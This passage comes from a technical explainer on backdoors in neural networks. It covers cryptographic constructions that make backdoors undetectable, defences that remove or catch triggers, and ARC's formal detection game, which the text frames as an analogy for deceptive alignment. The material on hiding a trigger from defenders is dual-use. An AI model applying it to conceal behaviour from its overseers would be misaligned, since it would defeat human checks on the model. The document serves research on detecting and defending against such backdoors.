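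Another option is to train the model a little further on trusted data to try to disrupt a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. Threshold units output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough and 0 otherwise. Any network of these units has an equivalent, larger by only a constant factor, that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not change. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not establish whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

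### Deeper networks and testers with unlimited time

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks. In these networks, the first layer multiplies an input of n bounded integers by a fixed m-by-n matrix of normally distributed random numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training can shape the later layers freely, as long as together they stretch or shrink distances by at most a bounded factor.

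In the backdoor built by Bogdanov and colleagues, the key is a list z of n entries, each 1 or −1, such that for every input x the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two different inputs as the same. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the backdoor's strength as the smallest gap between outputs that any efficient outsider can produce with a pair of different inputs, divided by the largest gap for the attacker's pairs. Under standard lattice assumptions, this ratio is at least about 2ⁿᐟᵐ divided by both √(nm) and the amount the later layers can distort distances. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, 2ⁿᐟᵐ is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000.

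Even testers with unlimited computing time have only a limited advantage in detecting this backdoor. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their advantage is at most about √(m/n), or about 0.1 in this example. The 2022 guarantee allows only a negligible advantage, but it applies only to efficient testers. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about √(m/n), so their bound can't be improved much.

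Unlimited time does not help a tester much, because a random matrix almost always has some suitable z by chance. Trying all 2ⁿ candidates would turn one up in an honestly trained network too. Only the attacker knows z, and the weights contain almost no evidence that anyone does. A complete explanation of such a network could list its colliding inputs but could not reliably establish whether anyone had planted them.

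Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the random Fourier backdoor, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides, so the backdoor, though still undetectable, gives its owner no power that other people lack.

Other researchers have extended the 2022 theorems in different directions. In 2024, researchers used iO to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and in language models, but their method requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. Bogdanov and colleagues regard such models as contrived. They also cite a 2026 result closer to practice, which covers already-trained image classifiers. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

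### Averaging over nearby inputs

A defender may be able to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 to replace a suspect model h, with outputs between −1 and 1, by its average over random perturbations of the input. The new model is h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)], where each entry of t is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove two bounds:

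- For any two inputs x and y, |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − y‖, where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between them.
- The average error of h̃ is at most the average error of h plus 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input entries and L is the most that the true answer can change per unit of distance.

The first bound assumes nothing about h except the range of its outputs, so it holds even if an attacker designed h. This does not contradict the obstacle to certification, because the certificate concerns h̃ and follows from the averaging, which does not require showing that h is sound. The second bound assumes that the true answer changes slowly with the input and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region. A user can avoid these assumptions by measuring the accuracy of h̃ directly.

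Averaging is fairly cheap. Running h about 1,060 times with fresh noise gives h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, however large d is.

Choosing σ is harder, because a larger σ protects against larger changes but loses more accuracy. With d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the averaging adds at most 0.1 to the error, and inputs 0.03 apart get outputs that differ by less than 0.25. But if the entries are zeros and ones, flipping a single entry moves the input a distance of 1, and the bound on the difference between outputs then exceeds 2, the largest difference possible. An attacker who knows σ can also plan changes too large for the averaging to neutralise. The method therefore works best if something else, such as a human reader, would notice such changes.

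### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) object in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can corrupt a model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one. The model then gets nearly all noisy copies of that input wrong too, while its overall accuracy barely changes. They suggest querying the model on typical random inputs instead and using its answers to work out the answer to the chosen input.

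For example, suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. Its errors can be corrected without knowing which inputs it gets wrong. To compute x + y, one picks a random u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three calls fails with probability about 15%, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right.

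For models, the aim is to produce answers close to those of an ideal clean model, which depends on the task but not on the suspect model. This requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the true answers to follow a known kind of pattern that the attacker cannot influence, which in general the user has to assume.

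One of their methods cleans a whole model whose inputs are lists of n entries, each 1 or −1, all equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of entries, such as x₁x₄ or x₂x₃x₇. Suppose a function whose weights are all either zero or at least 0.3 in size approximates the truth with a mean squared error of at most 0.0025, and the suspect model's error is also at most 0.0025. Then each weight in the suspect model is within 0.1 of the corresponding weight in that function. So whatever the attacker did, weights that should be zero are at most 0.1 in size, and the others are at least 0.2. A standard algorithm can efficiently find the large weights among the 2ⁿ possibilities by querying the suspect model. The defender then discards the attacker's values and re-estimates these weights from fresh data.

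Removing a backdoor can take much less computation than training a new model. For decision trees that reach an answer in at most log₂ n yes-or-no questions, removal takes polynomial time. The known method for learning these trees from random examples takes roughly n to the power log₂ n steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 1,024, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

A second method corrects one answer at a time, for tasks in which the truth is close to a linear function and the inputs are uniform over a convex region. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, each uniformly distributed on its own. The suspect model is probably right about both, so the defender extends the line through their values to the input, repeats this with new points, and takes the median. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on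 n. However, it guarantees an error of at most δ only if the suspect model is within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. For polynomials of degree k, the model must be within δ/(Cnk²)ᵏ, where C is a constant, so the requirement quickly becomes stricter as k grows.

No such method of removing backdoors can work for every task. If the correct answer for each input is an independent coin toss, querying the model about one input reveals nothing about any other, and removing a backdoor is no easier than learning the task from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues call their 2024 results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually protect real models. Nobody has shown that recognising images or writing text has the structure the proofs need. The proofs also require that the attacker has no control over the task, whereas in the Alignment Research Center's backdoor game the attacker chooses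 the function and the trigger is random.

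## Can a backdoor be caught at the moment it is triggered?

An attacker gains nothing from a backdoor until somebody gives the model a trigger. At that moment the defender has both the model and the trigger, and has to judge only that one input. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Christiano and colleagues model this situation as a formal game and work out, up to a constant factor, how often a defender with unlimited computing time can win.

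### The game, move by move

The game uses functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. A language model returns much more than one bit, but its output can be read one bit at a time. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the paper, ARC doubts that the restriction makes a fundamental difference. Every function in the game belongs to a fixed class F, such as all the functions that networks of a certain shape can compute. A tolerance ε limits how much the attacker may change.

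1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger t from D.
3. The attacker sees t and chooses a backdoored function g from F. This g is valid if g(t) ≠ f(t) and if g and f disagree with probability at most ε on an input from D.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input x from D, or g with the trigger t.
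5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins if the pair was (f, x), and rejecting wins if it was (g, t). The defender also wins if the pair was (g, t) and g was not valid.

The defender can read the full description of the function, including all its weights if it is a network. They also get the input, the output and ε, and can draw any number of random inputs from D along with the function's outputs on them. They never see the other function, so they cannot compare the two.

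The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some randomised algorithm wins this game with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. This means that for every D and every f in F, if the attacker chooses the g that minimises the algorithm's chance of winning for each trigger t, the average of those chances over t is still at least 1 − δ. Tossing a coin wins half the time, so the definition is only meaningful for a confidence above ½.

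In the earlier example of the bank, f would be an honest loan classifier, D the distribution of ordinary applications, and t one application that the dishonest company wants the classifier to get wrong. The bank only has to decide whether to trust the classifier's answer on the current application. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that deciding whether the classifier has a backdoor can be infeasible. Christiano and colleagues argue that checking each input is enough if the attacker has only one opportunity to tamper with the model, because the defender can add the check afterwards.

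Because outputs are 0 or 1, detecting a trigger means working out what the clean function would have answered. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the 2024 removal methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues. In those methods, the defender only queries the model, and its answers need to be accurate only on average. The defender in ARC's game may read the code but has to recover the clean function's exact answer.

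### Why chance has to pick the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess at random, even for a very simple class of functions. For each input s, let F contain the function that returns 1 on s and 0 everywhere else, called the spike at s. Let D be the uniform distribution over all 2ⁿ inputs.

An attacker who controls the trigger can pick t at random, let f be the spike at t, and let g be the spike at another random input s. These two functions disagree only on s and t, so g is valid for any ε of at least 2/2ⁿ, which is about 6 × 10⁻³⁹ for 128-bit inputs. Whether the coin selects the clean pair or the backdoored pair, the defender receives a spike at a random place and an unrelated random input. (A small adjustment deals with the rare case in which the two places coincide.) No method can therefore win more than half the time, whatever its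 computing power.

An attacker who learns the trigger t before choosing the original function f can pick an f that already behaves oddly at t, then present the repaired version as the backdoored one. This is possible even if t is random. The rules therefore require the attacker to commit to f before t is drawn at random.

With the moves in that order, the same class is easy to defend, at least when all inputs are equally likely. The attacker commits to f, the spike at some s, and then t is drawn at random and almost certainly differs from s. In that case f(t) = 0, so g must return 1 on t, and the only function in F that does so is the spike at t. A defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 loses only if a random input lands on s, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

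ARC would like the difference between f and g to come from the model's internal reasoning, such as its judgement of whether it is still in training. That is harder to formalise, so the random trigger serves as a substitute. A later section covers how well a random trigger represents deception.

### VC dimension and the theorem

How much the attacker can do depends on how flexible the class F is, and the standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

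The class of spikes has VC dimension 1, because it can label any one input 0 or 1 but cannot label two inputs 1 at once. The functions that divide a plane by a straight line and label one side 1 and the other 0 have VC dimension 3. They can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can label no set of four points in all sixteen ways. A class needs at least 2ᵈ functions to shatter d inputs. Networks of one shape with a million 32-bit weights can compute at most 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different functions, so their VC dimension is at most 32 million. ARC takes the VC dimension of neural networks to be roughly the number of weights.

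Learning theorists use the VC dimension to work out how many random examples a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues prove that it also settles the backdoor game when the defender has unlimited computing time. The best confidence with which F is ε-defendable is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity that lies between two fixed multiples of dε when d is large. The defender can therefore win with a probability that approaches 1 if and only if ε becomes small compared with 1/d. The proof gives explicit constants. Some defender always achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker always holds the defender to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or to ½ if that is larger. For a class with d = 10⁶, the two bounds come to:

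| Tolerance ε | The best defender wins at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 50% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 50% | 95% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.85% | 99.995% |

The two bounds on the chance of losing differ by a factor of about 30. For a tolerance such as 10⁻⁷, the theorem therefore allows a chance of winning anywhere from 50% to 95%.

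ARC argues that the favourable case, where ε is small compared with 1/d, is the relevant one. Suppose f is a well-behaved model and g is one that misbehaves on rare inputs. If ε were large compared with 1/d, and if developers choose the size of the training set roughly in proportion to the number of weights, then f and g would often disagree during training, and training would correct the misbehaviour. With d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁶, for example, g would go wrong on about a hundred of 10⁸ training examples.

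No real defender has unlimited time, but *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024), a short talk on the same work, explains why such a defender is still worth studying. Researchers can sometimes approximate a theoretical algorithm that needs a lot of computation with a technique that needs less. ARC's example is gradient descent, which developers use in place of optimal learning algorithms that would take too much computation to run.

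### How the attacker wins when ε is large

Suppose ε is at least 1/d. The attacker chooses a set S of d inputs that F shatters and makes D the uniform distribution on S. For each of the 2ᵈ labellings of S, the attacker fixes one function in F that produces it, then picks f at random from these functions.

A trigger t is then drawn at random from S. The attacker flips only the label of t and chooses a function g in F that matches the new labelling, which exists because F shatters S. Since g differs from f only on t, which has probability 1/d, g is valid.

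The defender now receives one of two pairs:

- In the clean case, they receive a uniformly random labelling of S and an independent random input from S.
- In the backdoored case, they receive a uniformly random labelling with one label flipped, together with the input whose label the attacker flipped.

Flipping one bit of a uniformly random string gives another uniformly random string. For any fixed t and any labelling L, the attacker ends with L only if they started from L with the label of t reversed, which has probability 2⁻ᵈ. So g is equally likely to be any of the 2ᵈ functions, whatever t is. The pair (g, t) therefore has exactly the same distribution as (f, x), and the defender wins half the time. For example, with three inputs, flipping the last label of 010 gives 011, which was just as likely to be the original labelling.

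The rules require the attacker to choose one specific f, but f is random in this argument. The conclusion still holds because, if the defender wins half the time on average over f, there is some f on which they win at most half the time, and an attacker who knows the defender's method can choose it.

With a smaller tolerance, the attacker can only use this strategy on some of the inputs. They choose one input s in S, give each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε, and give s the remaining probability. They only use functions that return 0 on s. With probability (d − 1)ε, the trigger is an input other than s, and the flipping argument works as before. Otherwise the trigger is s, the attacker has no valid g, and the defender can safely accept. The defender therefore wins at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 of the time. With d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the defender loses at least one game in about 20,000.

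This proof does not rely on obfuscation or limits on computing time. When ε is at least 1/d, a defender who knew every output of g and fully understood how g computed them would still have to guess whether g was backdoored, because nothing about g shows whether it was the function the attacker started with.

### Retraining on the model's own answers

When ε is small, the defender can win without explaining the model. They draw random inputs from D, record the suspect function's answers, and train a new model from scratch on these labelled examples. Then they compare the new model's answer on the given input with the suspect function's, and reject if the two differ.

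This works because the backdoor affects very few inputs. If the defender received g and none of the sampled inputs falls where g and f disagree, the examples are the same ones f would have produced. On the trigger, the new model will then probably give f's answer, which differs from g's.

Christiano and colleagues use a learning method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 labelled examples, it predicts the label of one more random input, with at most a d/m chance of error for any function in the class. According to *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026), this is the best possible order of error.

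The method considers all m inputs, including the new, unlabelled one. It lists every labelling of them that some function in F can produce, and joins two labellings with a line if they differ on exactly one input. According to *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017), the lines can always be turned into arrows so that at most d arrows lead away from any labelling. The known labels leave either one or two possible labellings. If there are two, a line joins them, and the method predicts the one its arrow points to. It errs only if that arrow leads away from the true labelling. At most d arrows do, so the method would err on at most d of the m inputs if each took a turn as the unlabelled one. All m inputs came from the same distribution, so the new one is equally likely to be any of them, and the chance of error is at most d/m.

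For spikes, m different inputs can be labelled either with all 0s or with a single 1. Every arrow can point towards the all-0 labelling, so the method always predicts 0. It is wrong only if the spike is at the new input, which has probability at most 1/m.

Suppose d = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and m = 10⁸. If the defender received the clean pair, the retrained model gives the wrong answer with probability at most d/m, or 1%. If they received the backdoored pair, the examples may also include an altered answer, with probability at most mε, or 1%. The defender therefore loses at most 1% of clean games and 2% of backdoored ones, and wins at least 98.5% overall.

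A larger m makes a better learner, but the examples are also more likely to include one of the attacker's altered answers. With a single retraining, the best choice of m gives a failure rate of at most about √(2dε), which is 1.4% here. The defender can do better by retraining many times on fresh examples and taking a majority vote. Altered answers can then spoil some of the votes without changing the result, so the defender can use a larger m. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), here 2 × 10⁹. Each vote then has up to a 20% chance of including an altered answer, but d/m falls to 0.05%.

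A majority vote can go wrong in two ways, and repetition cures only one of them:

- Altered answers reach the examples. This happens independently in each vote, with probability at most 1/5. With r votes, the chance that it happens in a quarter of them or more is at most exp(−r/200), which is below 0.005% for 2,000 votes.
- The learner gets the input wrong even from clean examples. These errors are not independent, because all the votes concern the same input, and an input that is hard to predict may defeat every one of them. On average at most a fraction d/m of votes go wrong like this, so the chance that a quarter or more do is at most 4d/m.

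If neither happens, fewer than half the votes are wrong. On a clean pair, the chance that more than half are wrong is at most 2d/m. Averaging the two cases gives a failure rate of about 3d/m, which is less than 15dε, or 0.15% in this example.

The second item is where the proof needs the trigger to be random. The learner may be wrong on up to a fraction d/m of inputs. An attacker who could choose the trigger would choose one of those inputs, but a random trigger is one of them with probability at most d/m.

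The game also makes backdoored inputs as common as clean ones, which would not be true in use. In the example, up to 0.1% of clean inputs could lead to a rejection. A defender who checks a million ordinary requests might raise a thousand false alarms, perhaps without seeing any triggers. A smaller ε would allow a larger m and fewer false alarms.

### Where the voting method comes from

ARC calls the defence "distillation plus ensembling" and credits it to work on poisoned training data. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who knows which test input they want the learner to get wrong, sees the training set, and can replace a fraction η of its examples. They proved that when some function in the class fits the uncorrupted data perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to dη.

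The learner splits the n training examples into about 7ηn groups, trains a separate model on each group, and lets the models vote. If there are a million examples and the attacker may replace 0.1% of them, the learner forms 7,000 groups of about 143 examples. The attacker's 1,000 replacements can spoil at most 1,000 groups. Reversing the vote takes 3,500 wrong models, so at least 2,500 models trained on clean data would also have to be wrong. If d = 1, each clean model is wrong with probability below 1%, and the chance that 2,500 are wrong on the same input is at most about 2%. The vote margin also shows how secure a prediction is. If 6,000 models agree and 1,000 disagree, the attacker would have to replace about 2,500 examples to change the result.

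Christiano and colleagues could not apply this theorem directly, because their attacker rewrites the function instead of tampering with a training set. The defender in their game produces the training data and can draw a new set for every vote. The attacker must choose g before the defender draws these samples, and so cannot aim the changes at particular examples. The two proofs are otherwise very similar, with ε in place of η.

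### Drawing a nearby function at random

The defender can also keep the suspect function and compare it with a similar one. Christiano and colleagues analyse a defender who draws a function h from F at random, strongly favouring functions close to the suspect one, and rejects the input if the two functions disagree on it. They credit Dmitry Vaintrob with an earlier version of the result.

Write w for the suspect function and |h − w| for the probability that h and w disagree on an input from D. The chance of drawing h is proportional to

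P(h) · exp(−m·|h − w|),

where P is a starting distribution over F and m is a number that the defender chooses. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution, and m corresponds to the inverse of the temperature. The factor exp(−m·|h − w|) is also roughly the probability that h and w agree on m random inputs, so m plays much the same part as the number of examples in the retraining defence.

With m = 10⁸, a function that disagrees with w on one input in a million has its weight multiplied by e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the defender will almost never draw it unless P favours it enormously. A function that disagrees with w on only one input in 10¹⁰ has its weight multiplied by 0.99, so a difference as small as the backdoor barely affects its chance of being drawn.

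The proof that this catches the trigger has two steps:

1. Replacing f by g as the centre of the distribution hardly changes it. The two functions disagree with probability at most ε, so |h − w| changes by at most ε for every h, and the exponential factor changes by at most exp(mε). Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 can contribute the same factor again. So the chance of drawing any particular h rises by at most a factor of exp(2mε), which is 1.02 for m = 10⁸ and ε = 10⁻¹⁰.
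2. A function drawn from the distribution around f usually agrees with f on a random input. For a suitable P, the chance that it does not is at most a constant times (d/m)·log(m/d).

The trigger t is a random input, so a function drawn around f would get f(t) wrong with only the small probability in step 2. A function drawn around g gets f(t) wrong at most exp(2mε) times as often. With m = 1/ε, the defender's chance of losing is at most a constant times dε·log(1/(dε)). This bound is worse than the voting bound by a logarithmic factor, about 9 when dε = 10⁻⁴, and Christiano and colleagues prove that this style of argument cannot avoid that factor.

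The defender can construct one suitable P by drawing m random inputs, choosing uniformly among the labellings of them that F allows, and taking any function that produces the chosen labelling. The guarantee then holds for every f, including one the attacker chooses adversarially. The defender can also test whether another P is good enough by drawing functions around w and measuring how often they disagree with w on random inputs. If mε is small, the error around f cannot be much larger than this measured rate.

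Learning theorists later used almost the same method against poisoned data. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers the case in which no function in the class fits the data perfectly. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an attacker can then force any deterministic learner to make at least about twice the error of the best function in the class. The 2025 paper's learner instead draws a function at random, with probability proportional to exp(−loss), where the loss grows with the function's errors on the training data. The paper proves that the extra error is about √(dη), ignoring logarithms, and that no learner can do better. For dη = 10⁻⁴, that is about 1% instead of 0.01%. ARC's game avoids this case by requiring f to belong to F exactly. A defender whose clean model fitted the class only approximately might face a similar increase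 in error.

Neither defence is practical in its exact form. The 1994 learning method takes exponential time because it must search for a suitable arrangement of the arrows. Whether an efficient defender can replace it depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues think the Boltzmann defence has better prospects, since it needs only one draw and no retraining from scratch. For a neural network, one might approximate the draw by adding random noise to the weights. They also hope the defence could catch misbehaviour already present in f, because the distribution changes little when f changes slightly. They have not tested either idea on a real network.

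## When must a defender with limited computing time fail?

The voting defence wins the backdoor game whenever the attacker's change is small enough, but it takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a polynomial-time defender's success depends on the class of functions F. Such a defender still wins on every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and on some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn. But if iO and one-way functions exist, it can do no better than guess at random on the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

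### Efficient defence and efficient learning

A class F is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every tolerance ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), a detection method wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Here n is the number of input bits, and every function in F must have a description of polynomial length.

Without the limit on ε, even a defender with unlimited time would fail, because no defender can do better than a coin toss once ε reaches 1/d. The definition lets the defender require a much smaller ε, as long as it is at least one over some polynomial. A smaller ε helps the defender because it restricts the attacker.

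The definition resembles the standard one for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives two small numbers, a and b, and examples (x, f(x)) with x drawn from a distribution D. With probability at least 1 − b, it must produce a polynomial-time program h that disagrees with f on at most a fraction a of inputs from D. F is efficiently PAC learnable if one algorithm does this for every f in F and every D, in time polynomial in n, 1/a and 1/b.

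For example, let F contain the functions that return 1 exactly when certain input bits have certain values, such as x₃ = 1 and x₇ = 0. The learner starts with a list of all 2n possible requirements. For each example labelled 1, the learner crosses out every requirement that the example violates. A false requirement is likely to survive only if inputs that would expose it are rare. A standard calculation shows that (2n/a)·ln(2n/b) examples are enough, which is about 200,000 for n = 100 and a = b = 0.01.

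Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender uses the same voting method as before, but trains each voter with the efficient learner instead of the 1994 method. To win with probability 1 − δ, the defender sets a and b to δ/12 and takes slightly more than 200·ln(1/δ) votes. The learner's mistakes then add at most δ/2 to the probability of losing, and altered answers among the examples add at most another δ/2.

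In the example above, with δ = 0.01, the defender needs 922 votes with about 3 million examples each, which a modern computer can handle easily. The tolerance has to be below about one in 15 million so that at most a fifth of the votes include an altered answer. A defender with unlimited time could tolerate changes about a hundred times as frequent.

### Defending functions that nobody can learn

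Some classes of functions are easy to defend although no efficient algorithm can learn them. Christiano and colleagues build one with a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns a random bit for each string and always returns the same bit for the same string. For each n-bit key K, the class contains the function that maps x to the oracle's output on K followed by x.

The defender can accept every time, because the attacker almost never has a valid g. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker could concentrate the distribution D on a few inputs, but changing the answer on any input whose probability is above ε exceeds the tolerance. If D is spread over rarer inputs, two random functions will almost certainly disagree on about half of them.

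Learning these functions is infeasible even in 1.5ⁿ steps. A learner with that much time can produce fewer than 2 to the power 1.5ⁿ hypotheses. Any fixed hypothesis agrees with a random function on at least three quarters of the inputs with probability at most exp(−2ⁿ/8). For n = 30, there are fewer than 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, each with a chance of agreeing that often below e to the power of minus 130 million. This argument covers only hypotheses that don't query the oracle. A hypothesis that does query it could compute f exactly if it contained the right key, but the learner would have to find that key among 2ⁿ possibilities by trial and error.

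The example relies on a random oracle, which real computers don't have. A fixed random table could replace the oracle, but it would be exponentially large, so nobody could evaluate the functions efficiently. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a PRF could take the oracle's place if one-way functions exist. They have not proved this, because two different PRF keys might give very similar functions, and an attacker could exploit such a pair.

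The other weakness is that the defender wins only because the attacker has no valid move. Christiano and colleagues fix this by adding a special case to each function. A description consists of a key K, one input s and a bit y, and the function returns y on s and behaves as before everywhere else. The attacker can always move the special case to the trigger t and give the wrong answer there. The resulting function g differs from f on at most two inputs, so it is valid for any ε of at least 2/2ⁿ when all inputs are equally likely. The defender reads s in the description and rejects if their input is s. They make a mistake on a clean pair only if the random input equals s, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

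This defence depends on the attacker having to describe the function within this class, where every description contains s in readable form. An attacker free to use any circuit that computes the same function could hide s by the method in the impossibility proof.

### Removing one input from a key

The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. This is a PRF with an extra procedure that takes the key K and one input t and produces a punctured key, K{t}, with two properties:

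- K{t} gives the same output as K on every input except t.
- Given t and K{t}, no efficient algorithm can tell the true output at t from a random one with more than a negligible advantage.

The PRF described in the first section already allows this. Each bit of the input determines whether we take the left or right branch in a tree whose root is the key. To puncture the key at t, we follow the path to t and publish the string for each branch not taken.

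With three input bits and t = 101, the branches not taken lead to the inputs that begin with 0, the inputs that begin with 11, and the input 100. Their strings let us compute the outputs on four, two and one inputs respectively, which covers every input except 101. No published string lies on the path to 101, and to anyone without K, the missing half of each generator output looks random and unrelated to the published half. For 128-bit inputs and keys, the punctured key is 128 strings, or 2,048 bytes. To get a function that returns 0 or 1, we keep one bit of each output.

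A punctured key alone would be useless to the attacker. *Constraining Pseudorandom Functions Privately* (Boneh, Lewi and Wu) notes that the key completely reveals t, since anyone can see which branch is missing. The attacker therefore needs iO to hide the puncture.

### The attack on polynomial-size circuits

The attacker makes all n-bit inputs equally likely and picks a random key K. The attack involves three programs, padded to the same size:

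- P₀ contains K and computes the PRF.
- P₁ contains K{t}, the input t and the correct output at t. It uses K{t} on every other input.
- P₂ is the same as P₁, except that it contains the opposite output at t.

The attacker commits to f = iO(P₀). Then t is drawn at random, and the attacker submits g = iO(P₂). The two functions differ only on t, so g is valid for ε = 2⁻ⁿ, which is smaller than one over any polynomial once n is large enough. The rules require a specific f, but as in the earlier proof, if the defender does badly on average over K, they do at least as badly for some K.

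To show that the clean pair and the backdoored pair look alike, Christiano and colleagues go from one to the other in three steps.

| What the defender receives | Why no efficient defender can tell it from the row above |
|---|---|
| iO(P₀) and a fresh random input | (This is the clean pair.) |
| iO(P₀) and t | t is also random and independent of K, so the two pairs have exactly the same distribution |
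| iO(P₁) and t | P₀ and P₁ compute the same function, so iO hides which one the attacker started from |
| iO(P₂) and t (the backdoored pair) | With K{t} alone, the correct output at t looks like a coin toss |

Moving from P₀ to P₁ changes the code but not the function. Knowing t does not help the defender, because iO's guarantee holds even against a reader who has full descriptions of both programs.

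The move from P₁ to P₂ changes the function, so iO's guarantee doesn't cover it. If an efficient defender could tell iO(P₁) from iO(P₂), we could use that defender to break the puncturable PRF. We are given t, K{t} and a bit that is either the correct output at t or random. We write the bit into the program, obfuscate the program and give the result to the defender. The correct bit always produces iO(P₁), while a random bit produces iO(P₁) half the time and iO(P₂) otherwise. The defender would therefore distinguish correct bits from random ones, which the second property of punctured keys rules out. This step also requires the obfuscator to be efficient.

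If no efficient algorithm has an advantage above u against iO or above v against the punctured output, an efficient defender wins with probability at most ½ + u/2 + v. Both u and v are negligible, so no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss. Seeing the function's outputs on random inputs doesn't help the defender, because all inputs are equally likely and the defender could generate such examples by running the code. The attacker needs only polynomial time.

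### Why the trigger's output looks ordinary

The hidden-input program from the section on obfuscation would lose this game, because its single output of 1 stands out among the 0s. A PRF's outputs, by contrast, are about half 0s and half 1s, in no pattern that an efficient observer can detect. The defender sees that the function returned 1 on t, but can't tell whether it should have returned 0. Retraining doesn't help either, because no efficient learner can predict the PRF's output on fresh random inputs noticeably better than chance. Such a learner would distinguish the PRF from coin tosses, and by definition no efficient algorithm can do that.

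A defender with unlimited time would almost always win. They could try all 2ⁿ keys, find one that matches the function on a few hundred random inputs, and compare its output on t with the function's. The general theorem from the previous section implies the same. If circuits in the class have descriptions of a trillion bits, the VC dimension is at most a trillion, and with n = 128 the defender loses at most about one game in 10²⁵. So the examples contain enough information to expose the trigger, but no efficient algorithm can extract that information. Christiano and colleagues note that other researchers found a similar gap for adversarial examples, where defence is statistically possible but computationally hard.

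The attack may not need general-purpose obfuscation. ARC suggests that a private puncturable PRF, whose punctured key hides which input was removed, might be enough. Boneh and colleagues built one from iO and another from multilinear maps, but attackers had already broken many of the basic assumptions about those maps.

Boneh and colleagues also describe an honest use for such hidden changes. The owner of a PRF can mark a copy by changing its output on one secret input, then recognise the copy later by testing that input. The mark must stay hidden, because anyone who knew the input could remove the mark by writing a program that changes the output there. Technically, such a watermark is almost the same as a backdoor in a PRF.

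### Catching triggers in decision trees

Christiano and colleagues also found that the defender needs hardly any computation for one natural class of functions, decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and goes left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf marked 0 or 1. Let s be the largest number of leaves allowed, where s is polynomial in n, and suppose that all inputs are equally likely.

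The defender runs the tree once on the input they received and counts the number k of different bits it checked. They reject if 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s. With this rule, the defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below δ²/s².

Take n = 20, s = 32 and δ = 0.1. The rule rejects when k is at least 9, and the attacker may change fewer than one input in 102,400. Suppose f checks x₁ and returns 0 if x₁ = 0. Otherwise f checks x₂ and returns its value. The trigger t begins with the bits 11, so f(t) = 1.

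To flip this answer, the attacker can make g keep checking bits after x₂ and return 1 as soon as one differs from t. Checking only up to x₁₆ would change one input in 65,536, which is too many, so g checks up to x₁₇ and changes one in 131,072. This g has 18 leaves, well within the limit, but t now reaches its leaf after 17 checks, so the defender rejects t. On f, no input needs more than two checks, so the defender accepts every clean pair.

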